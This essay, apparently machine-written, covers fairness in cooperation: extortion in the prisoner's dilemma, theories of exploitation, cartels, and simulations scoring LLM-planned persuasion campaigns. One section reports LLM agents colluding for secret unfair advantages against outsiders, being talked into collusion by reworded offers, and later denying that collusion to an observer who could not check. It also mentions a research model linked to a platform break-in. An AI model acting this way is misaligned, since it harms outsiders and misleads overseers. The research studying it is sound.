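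*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* supports this doubt. When the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, they learned to cooperate about equally with extortionate and generous programs, and the extortionate programs earned more. More than half of the extortionate players ended with a higher average than mutual cooperation would have given them. The extra rounds may have let people learn which choices earned more, or people may have seen no point in punishing a machine. The experiment changed both conditions, so it can't separate these explanations.

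People also try extortion themselves. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that extortion worked only in games where it could be part of an equilibrium, in which neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. In other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation break down. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that a bonus for competitiveness can also help extortioners hold out against partners who try to discipline them.

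Unequal power makes extortion easier. In one condition of the experiment in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player in each group could replace a partner. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 became extortioners.

| | Powerful player extorts | Powerful player doesn't extort |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful player cooperates | 37.1% | 51.9% |
| Partners cooperate | 59.2% | 51.9% |
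| Powerful player earns per round | 27.1 cents | 22.1 cents |
| Partners earn per round | 16.1 cents | 22.1 cents |

The two sides' cooperation rates average about 48% with an extortioner and 52% without one. Someone who saw only these averages would notice little difference, although the extortioners' partners earned about a quarter less.

### How language models respond

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested five small open models against the programs from Hilbe's experiment, with 50 games of 30 rounds for each program. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The table shows how much more often each player cooperated with generous programs than with extortionate ones, in percentage points.

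| Player | Difference |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | +53 |
| Hilbe's students | +34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | +33 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | +2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −12 |

Llama cooperated more with the extortioners than with the generous programs, and was more likely to cooperate after a partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. Jung and colleagues describe this as passive compliance, which leaves a model open to exploitation. But a player trying to maximise its points should comply with these particular extortioners. Llama's behaviour looks like a defect only if we think a player should sometimes give up points to resist an unfair division, or if the same habit would lose it points against other partners.

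The reasoning models mostly fell into mutual defection with the extortioners. Qwen's written reasoning suggests that this had a different cause from the students' resistance, although the two look alike. Qwen often calculated the expected points from a single round and concluded that defecting was better, without considering the effect on later rounds. When Jung and colleagues reminded it that the best move in one round might not give the highest total, it cooperated more steadily with generous programs, and the difference rose from 53 points to 80. It still stopped cooperating with the extortioners, although cooperating would have raised its total there too. Calculation alone doesn't explain this refusal. Qwen may have been following a simple rule of answering defection with defection, which requires no idea of fairness.

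### What would a fair division be?

Vera and Tom have the same options and payoffs, and Vera's contribution doesn't seem to entitle her to more. Most theories of fairness therefore favour 3 points each, but for different reasons, which lead to different verdicts when people's positions are unequal.

Rawls saw a just society as a fair system of cooperation. Each participant must be able to reasonably accept its terms, provided that everyone else accepts them too, and everyone who does their part should benefit compared with a suitable benchmark. Tom benefits compared with mutual defection, but Rawls's benchmark is equality. He allows unequal shares of income and wealth only if they benefit the people who get the least. A division that gave Vera 6 points and Tom 3.5 could pass this test if no other division gave the worse-off player more. Vera's actual strategy fails it because Tom gets 1.91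 points, and equal shares would give him 3.

Rawls also asked what terms people would choose if they didn't know which position they would occupy. Someone equally likely to be Vera or Tom would average 2.82 points under extortion and might get only 1.91, while equal cooperation would guarantee her 3. However, Rawls designed his principles for a society's main institutions, such as its constitution and economy, so they don't automatically settle what one player owes another.

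David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), tried to derive fairness from rational bargaining between people who need not care about one another. Each person starts from what she would have without an agreement. She claims the most she could get while leaving the other person no worse off than without one. Her relative concession is the part of this possible gain that she gives up:

relative concession = (claim − what she receives) / (claim − what she would have without an agreement)

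The fair agreement makes the largest relative concession as small as possible, a rule Gauthier calls minimax relative concession. Without an agreement, Vera and Tom would each have 1 point. The most either could get while leaving the other with 1 is 13/3, the same limit Press and Dyson found for extortion. Each therefore has a possible gain of 10/3.

| Division | Vera's concession | Tom's concession |
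|---|---|---|
| 3 for each | 40% | 40% |
| 3.73 for Vera, 1.91 for Tom | 18% | 73% |

The largest concession is 40% under equal cooperation and 73% under extortion. Extortion therefore fails Gauthier's rule, whether or not Vera cares about Tom.

The rule gives unequal shares when people start from unequal positions. Suppose two fishers, Marek and Ines, can earn €100 a day together, while Marek could earn €40 alone and Ines nothing. Marek's claim is €100 and Ines's is €60. Their relative concessions are equal, at 50%, when Marek gets €70 and Ines €30. If Marek can earn €40 alone because he spent years learning to fish, many people would find this fair. If he inherited the only boat, someone who agrees with Rawls would ask whether the rules of inheritance are fair before accepting Marek's starting point. Under Gauthier's theory, Marek couldn't count the €40 if he earned it by cutting Ines's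 nets, because people may not improve their bargaining position by making others worse off.

Equal relative concessions can also impose very unequal hardship. If Ines needs €35 a day to feed her family, the €30 leaves her children hungry, while Marek may give up only a holiday. Gauthier measures each person's concession against her own possible gain, so his rule doesn't require comparing one person's welfare with another's, but it also ignores the difference between hunger and a missed holiday.

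### When a deal benefits both sides

Not everyone agrees that an arrangement can be exploitative if both sides gain from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation quotes a 1974 definition under which the exploiter can gain only if the other person loses. Under this definition, Vera doesn't exploit Tom if we compare his score with what he would get from mutual defection, but she does if we compare it with what he would get from equal cooperation. Under a 1988 definition in the same entry, people aren't exploited if they get what they desperately need at a fair and reasonable price.

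To apply that definition, we need to know what price is fair. Alan Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996), which concentrates on deals that both sides accept and benefit from, bases the answer on competition. Suppose a driver is stuck in the snow at night and a farmer offers to pull her car out for €500, when the usual price is €80. She agrees and is much better off than if he had stayed at home. In Wertheimer's view, the farmer exploits her because he charges far more than he could in a competitive market with informed buyers and sellers. Richard's *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* describes this as the idea that exploitation is a form of disequilibrium price in a defective market.

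Competition would also help Tom. If he could easily change partners, someone could attract him by enforcing a factor of 2 instead of 3, someone else could offer 1.5, and eventually he would get equal terms. In the experiment with unequal power, the players on only one side could replace a partner, and only those players could extort.

But a competitive price may seem unfair. If a town has one factory job for every ten people who need work, wages may be very low even though no employer has special power over anyone. Wertheimer's standard gives little reason to call these wages exploitative. Someone who follows Rawls could still object to the institutions that left the workers with so few options.

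Another objection is that if it would have been permissible to offer nothing, it can't be wrong to offer a deal that benefits both sides. The farmer was free to stay in bed, and the driver prefers his expensive help to no help. When employers make this argument about wages, Richard calls it the nonworseness claim. He contrasts it with the view that employers can exploit workers even if they had no duty to employ them. Other duties are conditional in the same way. For example, someone who agrees to referee a football match has to treat both teams fairly, even though they had no duty to referee it.

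The objection is more persuasive as a warning about remedies. If the law forbade the farmer to charge more than €80, he might stay at home, and the driver would spend the night in her car. An arrangement can therefore be unfair and still be better for the victim than a ban. Tom is in the driver's position if nobody else will play with him, so we can criticise Vera's terms and still advise him to accept them.

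### Points, work and pressure

Vera and Tom divide only points, but people who cooperate also divide work, and they can receive equal benefits for unequal effort. In the valley where women do most of the unpaid clearing of the irrigation channels, the committee could give every household the same amount of water. This arrangement would get a perfect score on a measure of fairness based only on water.

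The same problem arises in Cleanup, a game that researchers use to study cooperation between AI agents. Agents earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained agents to value both other agents' rewards and an equal distribution of rewards. These agents collected more apples and shared them more equally than the comparison agents. But two agents with the same number of apples may have done very different amounts of cleaning, so we would also have to measure how much each agent cleans to find out whether they share the work fairly.

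Groups can divide effort unfairly even when everyone shares a goal. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, subgroups had to reach a common target, and people voted for representatives who put their own subgroup's success first. The researchers suspected that voters wanted someone who would make the other subgroups cover missing contributions. If this works, everyone benefits from reaching the target, but some people contribute much more than others. Equal effort isn't always fair either, since an hour of digging is much harder for a man with a bad back than for his healthy neighbour.

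Influence can also fall unevenly on people. Suppose the flood-barrier council finds that frightening letters work best on people who live alone, so it sends letters only to them. Every household pays €10 and gets the same protection, but only people who live alone are frightened so that the town can reach its target. Scoring ethical cooperation in simulations therefore requires choosing whether fairness concerns payoffs, effort or exposure to influence.

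Making exposure equal isn't enough, because frightening everyone would equalise the burden but still be manipulative. Unequal exposure can also be fair, provided the council can give the people it singles out a reason they could accept. It could justify sending reminders only to households that haven't paid, but not targeting people because they are easy to frighten.

### Cooperation against outsiders

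A cooperating group can also treat all its members well and still harm outsiders, as when competing companies form a cartel to keep prices high. Press and Dyson mention cartel pricing as a standard example of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each company would gain by undercutting the others, but all of them earn more if nobody does.

Suppose four ferry companies serve an island, and carrying a passenger costs them €4. When they compete, they charge €5 and carry 1,000 passengers a day, for a total daily profit of €1,000. They then agree to charge €9. Only 600 people a day still travel, but the total profit rises to €3,000, which the companies share equally. The owners joined freely, show one another their accounts and keep their word. If we judge only how they treat one another, their cooperation rate, autonomy, epistemic integrity and fairness are all 1, and so is their Ethical Cooperation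 Score.

The 600 remaining passengers pay €4 more each, or €2,400 in total. The other 400 stay at home. If the highest prices they would have paid are spread evenly between €5 and €9, they lose an average benefit of €2 each, or €800 in total. The passengers therefore lose €3,200 a day so that the companies can gain €2,000. If one owner cheated by cutting her price, she would lower the cooperation rate and make most of the people affected by the cartel better off.

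This is why governments often try to make cartels fail. Many competition authorities offer immunity to the first company that confesses, which puts the cartel's members in much the same position as Tucker's prisoners. Measures that encourage cooperation can also help cartels. Binding contracts, which made selfish agents cooperate in CoopEval, would enforce a price-fixing agreement just as well as a useful one.

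Cooperation can be fair to outsiders even when some of them lose by it. If two bakers work together to make better bread, a third may lose her customers. To tell fair losses from unfair ones, it helps to ask, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon does, whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle that allows an action. Ferry passengers could reasonably reject a principle that lets companies agree to overcharge them, since it costs them money and gives them nothing in return. The third baker has a weaker complaint, because a rule that protected her would leave everyone else with worse bread.

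### AI agents that accept an unfair advantage

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) studied whether AI agents would join an alliance against outsiders. They gave agents running on twelve language models the chance to share a secret advantage with one other player in a four-player game. The alliance formed only if both partners agreed. There were two kinds of advantage, and the standard offer described both as secret and unfair to the other players.

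Ten of the twelve models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. Zeng and Rudzicz then changed the description but not the advantage. The table shows acceptance rates for six of the models, given as a range where the rate differed between the two kinds of advantage.

| Model | Described as secret and unfair | Described neutrally | Ethical concerns raised |
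|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 0–3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 98–100% | 100% | 0–16% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58–90% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 49–100% | 0% |

Raising ethical concerns greatly reduced acceptance by every larger model that had accepted the standard offer, but three of the four smallest models still accepted more than half the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the standard offer but often accepted the same advantage when a neutral description left out both the unfairness and the adversarial language, so rewording the offer could get them to collude. Leaving out only the statement that the advantage was unfair had less effect. Claude still always refused, and Qwen accepted one kind of advantage 86% of the time but never the other.

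High acceptance rates don't necessarily show a willingness to harm others. The ten accepting models also took nearly every tool that the researchers offered equally to all players, so some of them may accept almost anything. The standard offer came from the game's designer, which may have made the advantage seem like part of the game. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed this detail, GPT-4.1's acceptance of one kind of advantage fell from 100% to 52%, though the rates for most of the other accepting models hardly changed.

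When Zeng and Rudzicz tested four small models, the players outside a two-player alliance did worse. They measured equality on a scale where 1 means that all four players earn the same. In a bluffing game, equality was 0.74 without an alliance and 0.60 or 0.69 with one, depending on the kind of advantage. In a version of Cleanup, it fell from 0.94 to 0.67 or 0.79. Measuring only how fairly the two allies treated each other could have missed the harm to the players left out.

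One refusal can protect the outsiders, because an alliance needs two willing members. GPT-4.1 accepted every standard offer, but it often chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, and Claude turned it down. As a result, only 30% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance when the alliance gave one kind of advantage, and only 3% when it gave the other. Claude kept the game fair by refusing to cooperate, like the member of the work crew who refused to dump waste in the river.

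Newer models showed similar weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 each accepted at least one kind of advantage every time it was offered in neutral terms with no mention of an observer. When Zeng and Rudzicz later asked agents that had accepted an advantage to report whether they had done so, the agents denied it in 72 of 456 cases, almost always when the observer couldn't check the record. When the observer couldn't check, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied it and Claude Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also often denied accepting fair tools, so its denials aren't good evidence that it was hiding something it regarded as wrong. But they show that allies can be open with each other while giving outsiders false information.

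AI systems have also harmed outsiders beyond such games. Zeng and Rudzicz cite an OpenAI report that attributes a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to an internal research model that was solving difficult tasks in ways its developers did not want.

### Who has to be included?

Autonomy and epistemic integrity can't rule out such cases if we apply them only to the group's members. The ferry owners are free and well informed. Extending epistemic integrity to the passengers would rule out a secret cartel, but the companies could publish their agreement and still charge €9. The three criteria therefore rule out this kind of harm only if fairness covers everyone the cooperation affects.

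Those people can be hard to find. They may have no vote in the group, and some may not know it has harmed them. An inspector who interviewed everyone on the ferries would hear from 600 people who pay too much, but she would have to search for the 400 who stayed at home, because they no longer appear in any company's records.

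## What did the simulations that score ethical cooperation find?

A simulation program records every agent, so the difficulty is deciding what to measure. To calculate the Ethical Cooperation Score in their March 2026 study, de Curtò and de Zarzà had to turn autonomy, epistemic integrity and fairness into numbers, and their results depend heavily on how they did it.

### Eighty agents and a campaign planner

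The March simulation has 80 agents on a network in which a few hubs have many links and most agents have few. It runs for 100 steps, and at each step every agent either cooperates or defects. Every ten steps, a campaign for cooperation targets 12% of the agents.

Three numbers describe each agent. Its disposition, *d*, represents how prosocial it is and starts at 0.42 on average. Its susceptibility, *s*, represents how easily campaigns affect it and averages 0.55. Its exposure, *e*, is the campaign pressure it has accumulated. A campaign raises the exposure of its targets, which then spreads to their neighbours and fades by 6% a step. The agent's chance of cooperating is

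σ(−0.25 + 2.1*d* + 0.85*es*)

The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and larger numbers come closer to 100%. For an average agent with no exposure, *x* is 0.63, which gives a 65% chance of cooperating. An exposure of 1 adds 0.85 × 0.55, or about 0.47, to *x* and raises the chance to 75%.

A campaign affects these agents only through the amount of exposure it delivers, so they respond identically to a lie and a true message that deliver the same amount. The formula also leaves out payoffs and other agents' choices, so being exploited can't make an agent less cooperative.

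A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, plans the campaigns. It receives a summary of the population and proposes a theme, an intensity, a group to target and a type of claim. The program then adds variants of this proposal and some deliberately manipulative alternatives, for a total of six candidates. De Curtò and de Zarzà compared three ways of choosing among them:

- **Rules and penalty.** This selector rejects any candidate that uses fear, makes exaggerated or misleading claims, or has an intensity above 0.80. It scores the rest, rewarding expected cooperation and subtracting points for manipulation risk and pressure on autonomy. The system also cuts each dose of exposure by 30% and makes exposure fade faster.
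- **Rules only.** This selector rejects the same candidates and then takes the most intense one left.
- **No rules.** This selector takes whichever candidate promises the largest increase in cooperation.

### More cooperation and a lower score

The table shows averages over the last 15 steps of the main run.

| | Rules and penalty | Rules only | No rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.873 |
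| Autonomy | 0.985 | 0.960 | 0.867 |
| Integrity | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| Fairness | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.888 |
| **ECS** | **0.741** | **0.733** | **0.645** |
| Average exposure | 0.135 | 0.370 | 1.235 |
| Gini coefficient of exposure | 0.254 | 0.201 | 0.198 |

The selector without rules produced the most cooperation and the lowest ECS. De Curtò and de Zarzà call this kind of result a "manipulative equilibrium", a stable state of cooperation that is efficient overall but ethically unacceptable. Here, "equilibrium" can only mean that the averages settle down while the campaigns continue. The agents don't compare strategies, so this isn't an equilibrium in the game-theoretic sense.

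The low score without rules recurred in five repetitions with different random numbers. Every run without rules (average 0.650) scored lower than every run with rules and a penalty (average 0.737). The evidence that the penalty itself raises the score is much weaker. Rules alone averaged 0.726, and a gap at least as large as the one between 0.726 and 0.737 would arise by chance about one time in five if the penalty had no effect.

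The comparison also does not isolate the penalty's effect. Campaigns chosen under the penalty were only 11% less intense than those under rules alone, but average exposure was 64% lower, so the smaller doses and faster fading must account for most of the drop in exposure.

The selector without rules chose a fear campaign all ten times, and de Curtò and de Zarzà describe these campaigns as misleading. The experimenters had added the fear campaigns to the list of candidates, while the language model consistently proposed moral appeals with factual claims. The selector chose the fear campaigns because they had the largest predicted increase in cooperation. The experiment shows how manipulative campaigns can win when a system selects campaigns only by their expected effect, but it doesn't show that language models tend to propose them.

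The main run also provides little evidence about whether banning fear and false claims adds anything to the intensity limit. The full system rejected 23 of 60 candidates, and all 23 exceeded the limit, so the bans caught nothing that the limit would have missed. None of the candidates was a calm lie, which only the ban on false claims could have stopped.

### Autonomy as a lack of exposure

The study calculates autonomy as

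autonomy = 1 − 0.18 × (average of *es* across all agents)

The product *es*, exposure times susceptibility, also appears in the formula for cooperation. Anything that raises it makes agents more cooperative and lowers their measured autonomy, so the trade-off is an assumption of the model. De Curtò and de Zarzà report that each extra percentage point of cooperation without rules came with a loss of more than one point of autonomy, which they call an unfavourable exchange rate. But they set that rate themselves when they chose 0.18. With 0.09, every agent would have behaved exactly as before, but rules alone would have scored slightly higher than rules and penalty, 0.749 to 0.747.

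The formula also can't distinguish between kinds of influence. In the town that wants a flood barrier, a volunteer who accurately explains the danger and a poster that exaggerates it would reduce autonomy equally if they produced the same exposure. Under Noggle's account of manipulation, only the poster would be manipulative.

### Integrity that survives lying

Surprisingly, integrity remained at 0.959 when every campaign was misleading. De Curtò and de Zarzà print no equation for integrity, but in their results it fell short of 1 by between 3% and 4% of average exposure under each of the three selectors (by 0.005, 0.012 and 0.041). Factual campaigns thus seem to have reduced integrity about as much per unit of exposure as misleading ones did.

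If so, the measure depends on how much campaigning reached the agents and hardly at all on whether it was true. The council that printed an invented payment figure on its bills could score nearly 1 if it didn't send too many, while honest volunteers who knocked on every door each week could score lower.

### A smaller gap but a less equal distribution

The fairness measure tracks the difference in exposure between hubs and agents at the edge of the network. This gap averaged 0.493 without rules, 0.165 with rules alone and 0.082 with rules and a penalty. In all three cases, the fairness score was below 1 by 22% or 23% of the gap. The measure addresses a real concern, that a campaign may put much more pressure on some agents than on others, but it does not account for payoffs, effort or outsiders.

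Although rules and penalty reduced the gap by 83%, the Gini coefficient of exposure rose from 0.198 to 0.254. This coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same exposure and approaches 1 when a few agents have nearly all of it. The gap can shrink without the Gini coefficient falling because the gap depends on the total amount of exposure and the coefficient does not. For example, if a hub's exposure falls from 2 to 0.2 and another agent's falls from 1 to 0.1, the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.1, but the hub still has two thirds of the total and the Gini coefficient stays the same.

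Smaller doses can therefore explain why the gap shrank, but not why the Gini coefficient rose. A July study with a very similar 80-agent model supports this. It found a Gini coefficient of 0.229 for campaigns aimed at random agents, both at a low dose and at one 2.2 times as large (De Curtò, de Zarzà and colleagues, 2026, *From LLM narratives to parameterized cooperation policies in multi-agent systems*). In the March study, the two selectors with the same rate of fading also had nearly the same coefficient, although average exposure was more than three times as high under one of them. The most likely cause of the increase is the faster fading under rules and penalty, which gave exposure less time to spread from the targets to their neighbours.

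A hub agent who objects to the amount of extra pressure on her is better off with the smaller gap. If she objects that the campaign singles her out, the Gini coefficient is more relevant, and by that measure the rules seem to have made matters slightly worse.

### Did the agents become prosocial?

De Curtò and de Zarzà asked whether high cooperation reflects genuine prosocial alignment. We can estimate how prosocial the agents in their model became by working backwards from the results. Without rules, an autonomy of 0.867 means that *es* averaged 0.74. A cooperation rate of 0.873 at that level of exposure requires an average disposition of about 0.74. With rules and penalty, the same calculation gives about 0.66. Both populations started at 0.42, so the population without rules, which received fear campaigns, became more prosocial by the model's own measure.

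The July study by de Curtò and colleagues shows how this can happen. In that model, an agent's disposition moves 3% of the way towards 1 whenever it cooperates and falls whenever it defects. Under the most effective campaigns, the average disposition rose from 0.449 to 0.739.

The March agents seem to change in a similar way. De Curtò and de Zarzà started populations with average dispositions from 0.20 to 0.70, and the final ECS varied only between 0.718 and 0.762. If dispositions had not changed, cooperation without exposure would have varied much more, from about 54% in the least prosocial population to about 77% in the most prosocial.

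In the July model, any act of cooperation improves the agent's character, whatever caused it. This is a crude version of Aristotle's account of habituation. The model therefore assumes that agents who cooperate for bad reasons can come to cooperate for good ones.

It also makes manipulation hard to detect afterwards. If the experimenters stopped all campaigns and let exposure fade to zero, the population that had received fear campaigns (disposition 0.74) would at first cooperate about 79% of the time, and the one under rules and penalty (disposition 0.66) about 76%. A transfer test that removed the influence would therefore make the manipulated population look slightly better.

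### What if nobody had campaigned?

The March study reports no run without campaigns, so it can't show how much cooperation the campaigns added. In the July study, agents that received no campaigns still reached a cooperation rate of 0.749, because cooperating kept raising their dispositions. The two models' formulas differ slightly, so this is only a rough guide to what the March agents would have done without campaigns.

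The March results suggest that the campaigns under rules and penalty did little. An autonomy of 0.985 means that *es* averaged only 0.083. This adds about 0.07 to the number inside the logistic function, which raises the cooperation rate by about one percentage point. The campaigns may have added a little more by raising dispositions early on.

A population without campaigns would have no exposure, so its autonomy would be 1. With no false claims and no gap in exposure, integrity and fairness should also be 1, and the ECS would equal the cooperation rate. If that rate were 0.749, as in the July study, sending no campaigns would score higher than the best system in the March study, which scored 0.741, though a difference this small between single runs of two different models doesn't establish that sending none is better. Without a comparison to a population without campaigns, we can't tell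 whether the rules made influence more ethical or mainly reduced the amount of it.

### Agents that judge the messages

*Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Curtò, de Zarzà and Calafate, 2026), a follow-up published in May, gave the agents a way to react to the content of a campaign's messages. In its simulation, 30 agents played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours for the usual payoffs. Every five rounds, a campaign sent a message to six of them.

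A formula first calculates an agent's base chance of cooperating from its disposition and personality, its neighbours' behaviour, its points and how often others have exploited it. The six personalities include idealists, sceptics and opportunists. When the agent receives a message, a language model prompted with the agent's personality rates how much the message changes the agent's willingness to cooperate, from −0.30 to +0.30. The agent's resistance then reduces this change. If the base chance is 0.40, the change is +0.20 and the resistance is 0.30, the final chance is 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.54.

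The language model never decides whether to cooperate. The researchers designed the simulations this way because language models tend to cooperate so readily in such games that the results would have been much the same in every condition.

They also replaced all three ethical measures:

- Autonomy is 1 − 0.35 × (share of messages that persuade) − 0.15 × (share that backfire). A message backfires if it lowers an agent's willingness to cooperate by more than 0.05.
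- Integrity is 1 if the campaign's claims are factual, 0.2 if they are exaggerated and 0 if they are misleading.
- Fairness is 1 minus the difference between the cooperation rates of hubs and agents at the edge of the network.

The three selectors were similar to those in March. The table shows averages over the last 20 rounds.

| | Rules and penalty | Rules only | No rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 0.300 | 0.297 | 0.277 |
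| Autonomy | 0.728 | 0.708 | 0.856 |
| Integrity | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Fairness | 0.823 | 0.812 | 0.848 |
| **ECS** | **0.176** | **0.169** | **0.000** |
| Messages that backfired | 31.7% | 29.2% | 43.3% |

The rules reduced cooperation in March but not here. De Curtò and colleagues think that misleading messages lost their effect because agents recognised them as manipulative and reacted against them. When the same study used agents that follow a formula and can't object to a message, cooperation was again much higher without rules (0.922) than with them (0.728). The conflict between cooperation and honesty in March may therefore depend on agents being unable to react against manipulation.

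However, some agents may have taken offence at a message's label more than at its claims. Messages under the rules were labelled "Community-approved message", while misleading fear messages were labelled "URGENT WARNING". Swapping the labels would show how much they matter. The small advantage in cooperation under the rules is also unreliable. Over five runs, cooperation averaged 0.275 with rules and penalty and 0.257 without rules, and the margins of error overlapped widely.

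The selector without rules ranked candidates by intensity and a confidence rating, and it kept choosing misleading campaigns however the agents responded, so it wasn't really maximising cooperation either. A selector that learned from results might have dropped these campaigns, which backfired 43% of the time.

### How the new measures changed the scores

Without rules, the integrity score of zero makes the whole ECS zero. De Curtò and colleagues defend this as a moral commitment to the view that other virtues can't make up for a lack of honesty. When they left integrity out of the score, the advantage of the rules disappeared. The same kind of campaign scored 0.959 for integrity in March and 0 in May. With the May measure, the March study's ECS without rules would have been 0 instead of 0.645.

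The fairness measure changed too, but it still leaves out payoffs. Hubs earned far more points than other agents however they played, because they had more partners. This didn't lower the fairness score as long as hubs and other agents cooperated at similar rates. A population in which everyone defected would also get a perfect fairness score.

The May study has no run without messages either. The nearest comparison is a June study, *LLM-Mediated Demand Response Coordination in Smart Microgrids* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026), in which households decide whether to cut their electricity use at peak times. It used almost the same 30-agent design and found a cooperation rate of 0.280 with no messages, compared with 0.300 in the May study with rules and penalty. If autonomy and integrity were both 1 without messages, and fairness stayed at 0.823, the ECS would be 0.280 × 0.823, or about 0.23,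 well above the 0.176 that rules and penalty achieved. The formulas in the two studies differ slightly, but the gap is large enough that a run without messages would probably have scored higher.

De Curtò and colleagues suggest that the sceptics in the May study can serve as a natural comparison, because none of them received a message. Their tendency to cooperate settled at about 0.24, compared with 0.48 for idealists. But the designers had given sceptics a lower base chance of cooperating than idealists, so the difference doesn't measure the messages' effect.

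### The autonomy paradox

Measured autonomy was higher without rules (0.856) than with them (0.728). Five repeated runs gave almost the same result (0.842 without rules and 0.725 with them). De Curtò and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox, because the agents that faced manipulation appear more autonomous.

The formula explains this result because it counts every successful persuasion as a loss of autonomy. With rules and penalty, the autonomy score fell by 0.27 in total. The 31.7% of messages that backfired took off 0.05, so persuasion must account for the other 0.22. Dividing 0.22 by 0.35 shows that about 64% of messages persuaded their targets, compared with about 23% without rules. Honest messages persuaded nearly three times as often.

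The autonomy formula measures how little messages change people's willingness to cooperate, which is closer to stubbornness than to self-government. Suppose one resident of the flooded town reads an accurate estimate of the risk, thinks it over and decides to pay, while her neighbour reads the same estimate and angrily resolves never to pay. Under the formula, the first resident loses more than twice as much autonomy as her neighbour, and a third resident who throws the letter away unread loses none. By most accounts of autonomy, though, the first resident has used her judgement well.

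De Curtò and colleagues partly accept this. They point out that the formula treats any large change in willingness, positive or negative, as a departure from an agent's independent behaviour. They also say that agents without rules scored higher because they resisted manipulation more forcefully. But forceful resistance also lowers the score, though less than persuasion does, so these agents scored higher because fewer of them gave in.

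The researchers conclude from the paradox that designers should filter messages before sending them, because even if agents resist manipulation, their resistance can't make a dishonest campaign honest. This is sensible, since nobody benefits from receiving lies they then have to reject. But the experiment doesn't test this advice, because the type of claim sets the integrity score before any agent responds. If every agent had seen through every lie, the score would still have been 0, even though nobody would have cooperated because of a false belief.

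Another result has the same explanation. When de Curtò and colleagues raised the agents' average resistance from 0.10 to 0.70, the ECS with rules and penalty rose from 0.174 to 0.183, while cooperation fell slightly, from 0.305 to 0.292. They conclude from the rules' growing advantage that rules and resistance complement each other. But the score without rules was 0 at every resistance level, so the advantage grew only by the rise from 0.174 to 0.183. They attribute that rise to less persuasion, and all the persuasion under the rules came from factual messages, so the agents scored higher because honest arguments persuaded them less.

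### How far the results extend

The May study repeated its comparison on three types of network, with five language models and once with 100 agents. Runs with rules had a higher ECS each time. Integrity was 1 in every run with rules and usually 0 in runs without them, which makes this agreement less impressive. De Curtò and colleagues warn against reading the huge standardised differences as ordinary effects on behaviour, since the integrity score leaves almost no room for variation. They also found no reliable difference between rules alone and rules with the penalty, and conclude that the simple bans produce most of the effect.

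When they made manipulative candidates much rarer, every measure under rules and penalty stayed the same to three decimal places. They take this as evidence that the filter neutralizes the threat. A simpler description is that the selector chose the same honest campaigns from both pools. A filter should do that, but the task was easy because every candidate's claims were correctly labeled as factual, exaggerated or misleading. A real filter would have to classify the claims without those labels, perhaps when the planner has a reason to disguise them.

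De Curtò and colleagues acknowledge that they invented the personalities, the resistance levels and the rate of manipulative proposals. They claim to have shown the direction of the rules' effect, but not how large it would be among people, and they want a study with human participants before anyone relies on the system. Researchers could include a group that receives no messages. They could also tell participants afterwards who wrote each message and how the system chose it, then ask those who had changed their minds whether they still agreed.

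## How should the criteria be weighed when they conflict?

A town could measure autonomy, epistemic integrity and fairness perfectly and still not know how much of one to give up for more of another. Somebody has to choose a method for combining them, and different methods can rank the same two outcomes differently. The March simulation is a convenient test case because its campaigns produced more cooperation without rules and better ethical scores with them.

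### Five ways to combine the scores

With rules and a penalty, the scores for cooperation, autonomy, integrity and fairness were 0.770, 0.985, 0.995 and 0.982. Without rules they were 0.873, 0.867, 0.959 and 0.888. We could combine them in at least five ways:

- **Multiply** the four scores, as the Ethical Cooperation Score does.
- **Average** them.
- **Judge by the worst component**, so that each population is only as good as its lowest score.
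- **Set minimums** for the three ethical criteria, reject any outcome that falls short, and choose the most cooperative of the rest.
- **Rank the criteria in strict order**, and look at the second only when two outcomes tie on the first.

De Curtò and de Zarzà published the two products in the table. The other figures, and the turning points discussed below the table, are calculated from the components they published.

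| Rule | With rules and penalty | Without rules | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 0.741 | 0.645 | With rules |
| Average | 0.933 | 0.897 | With rules |
| Worst component | 0.770 (cooperation) | 0.867 (autonomy) | Without rules |
| Minimum of 0.90 | Passes | Fails on autonomy and fairness | With rules |
| Strict order, autonomy first | 0.985 | 0.867 | With rules |

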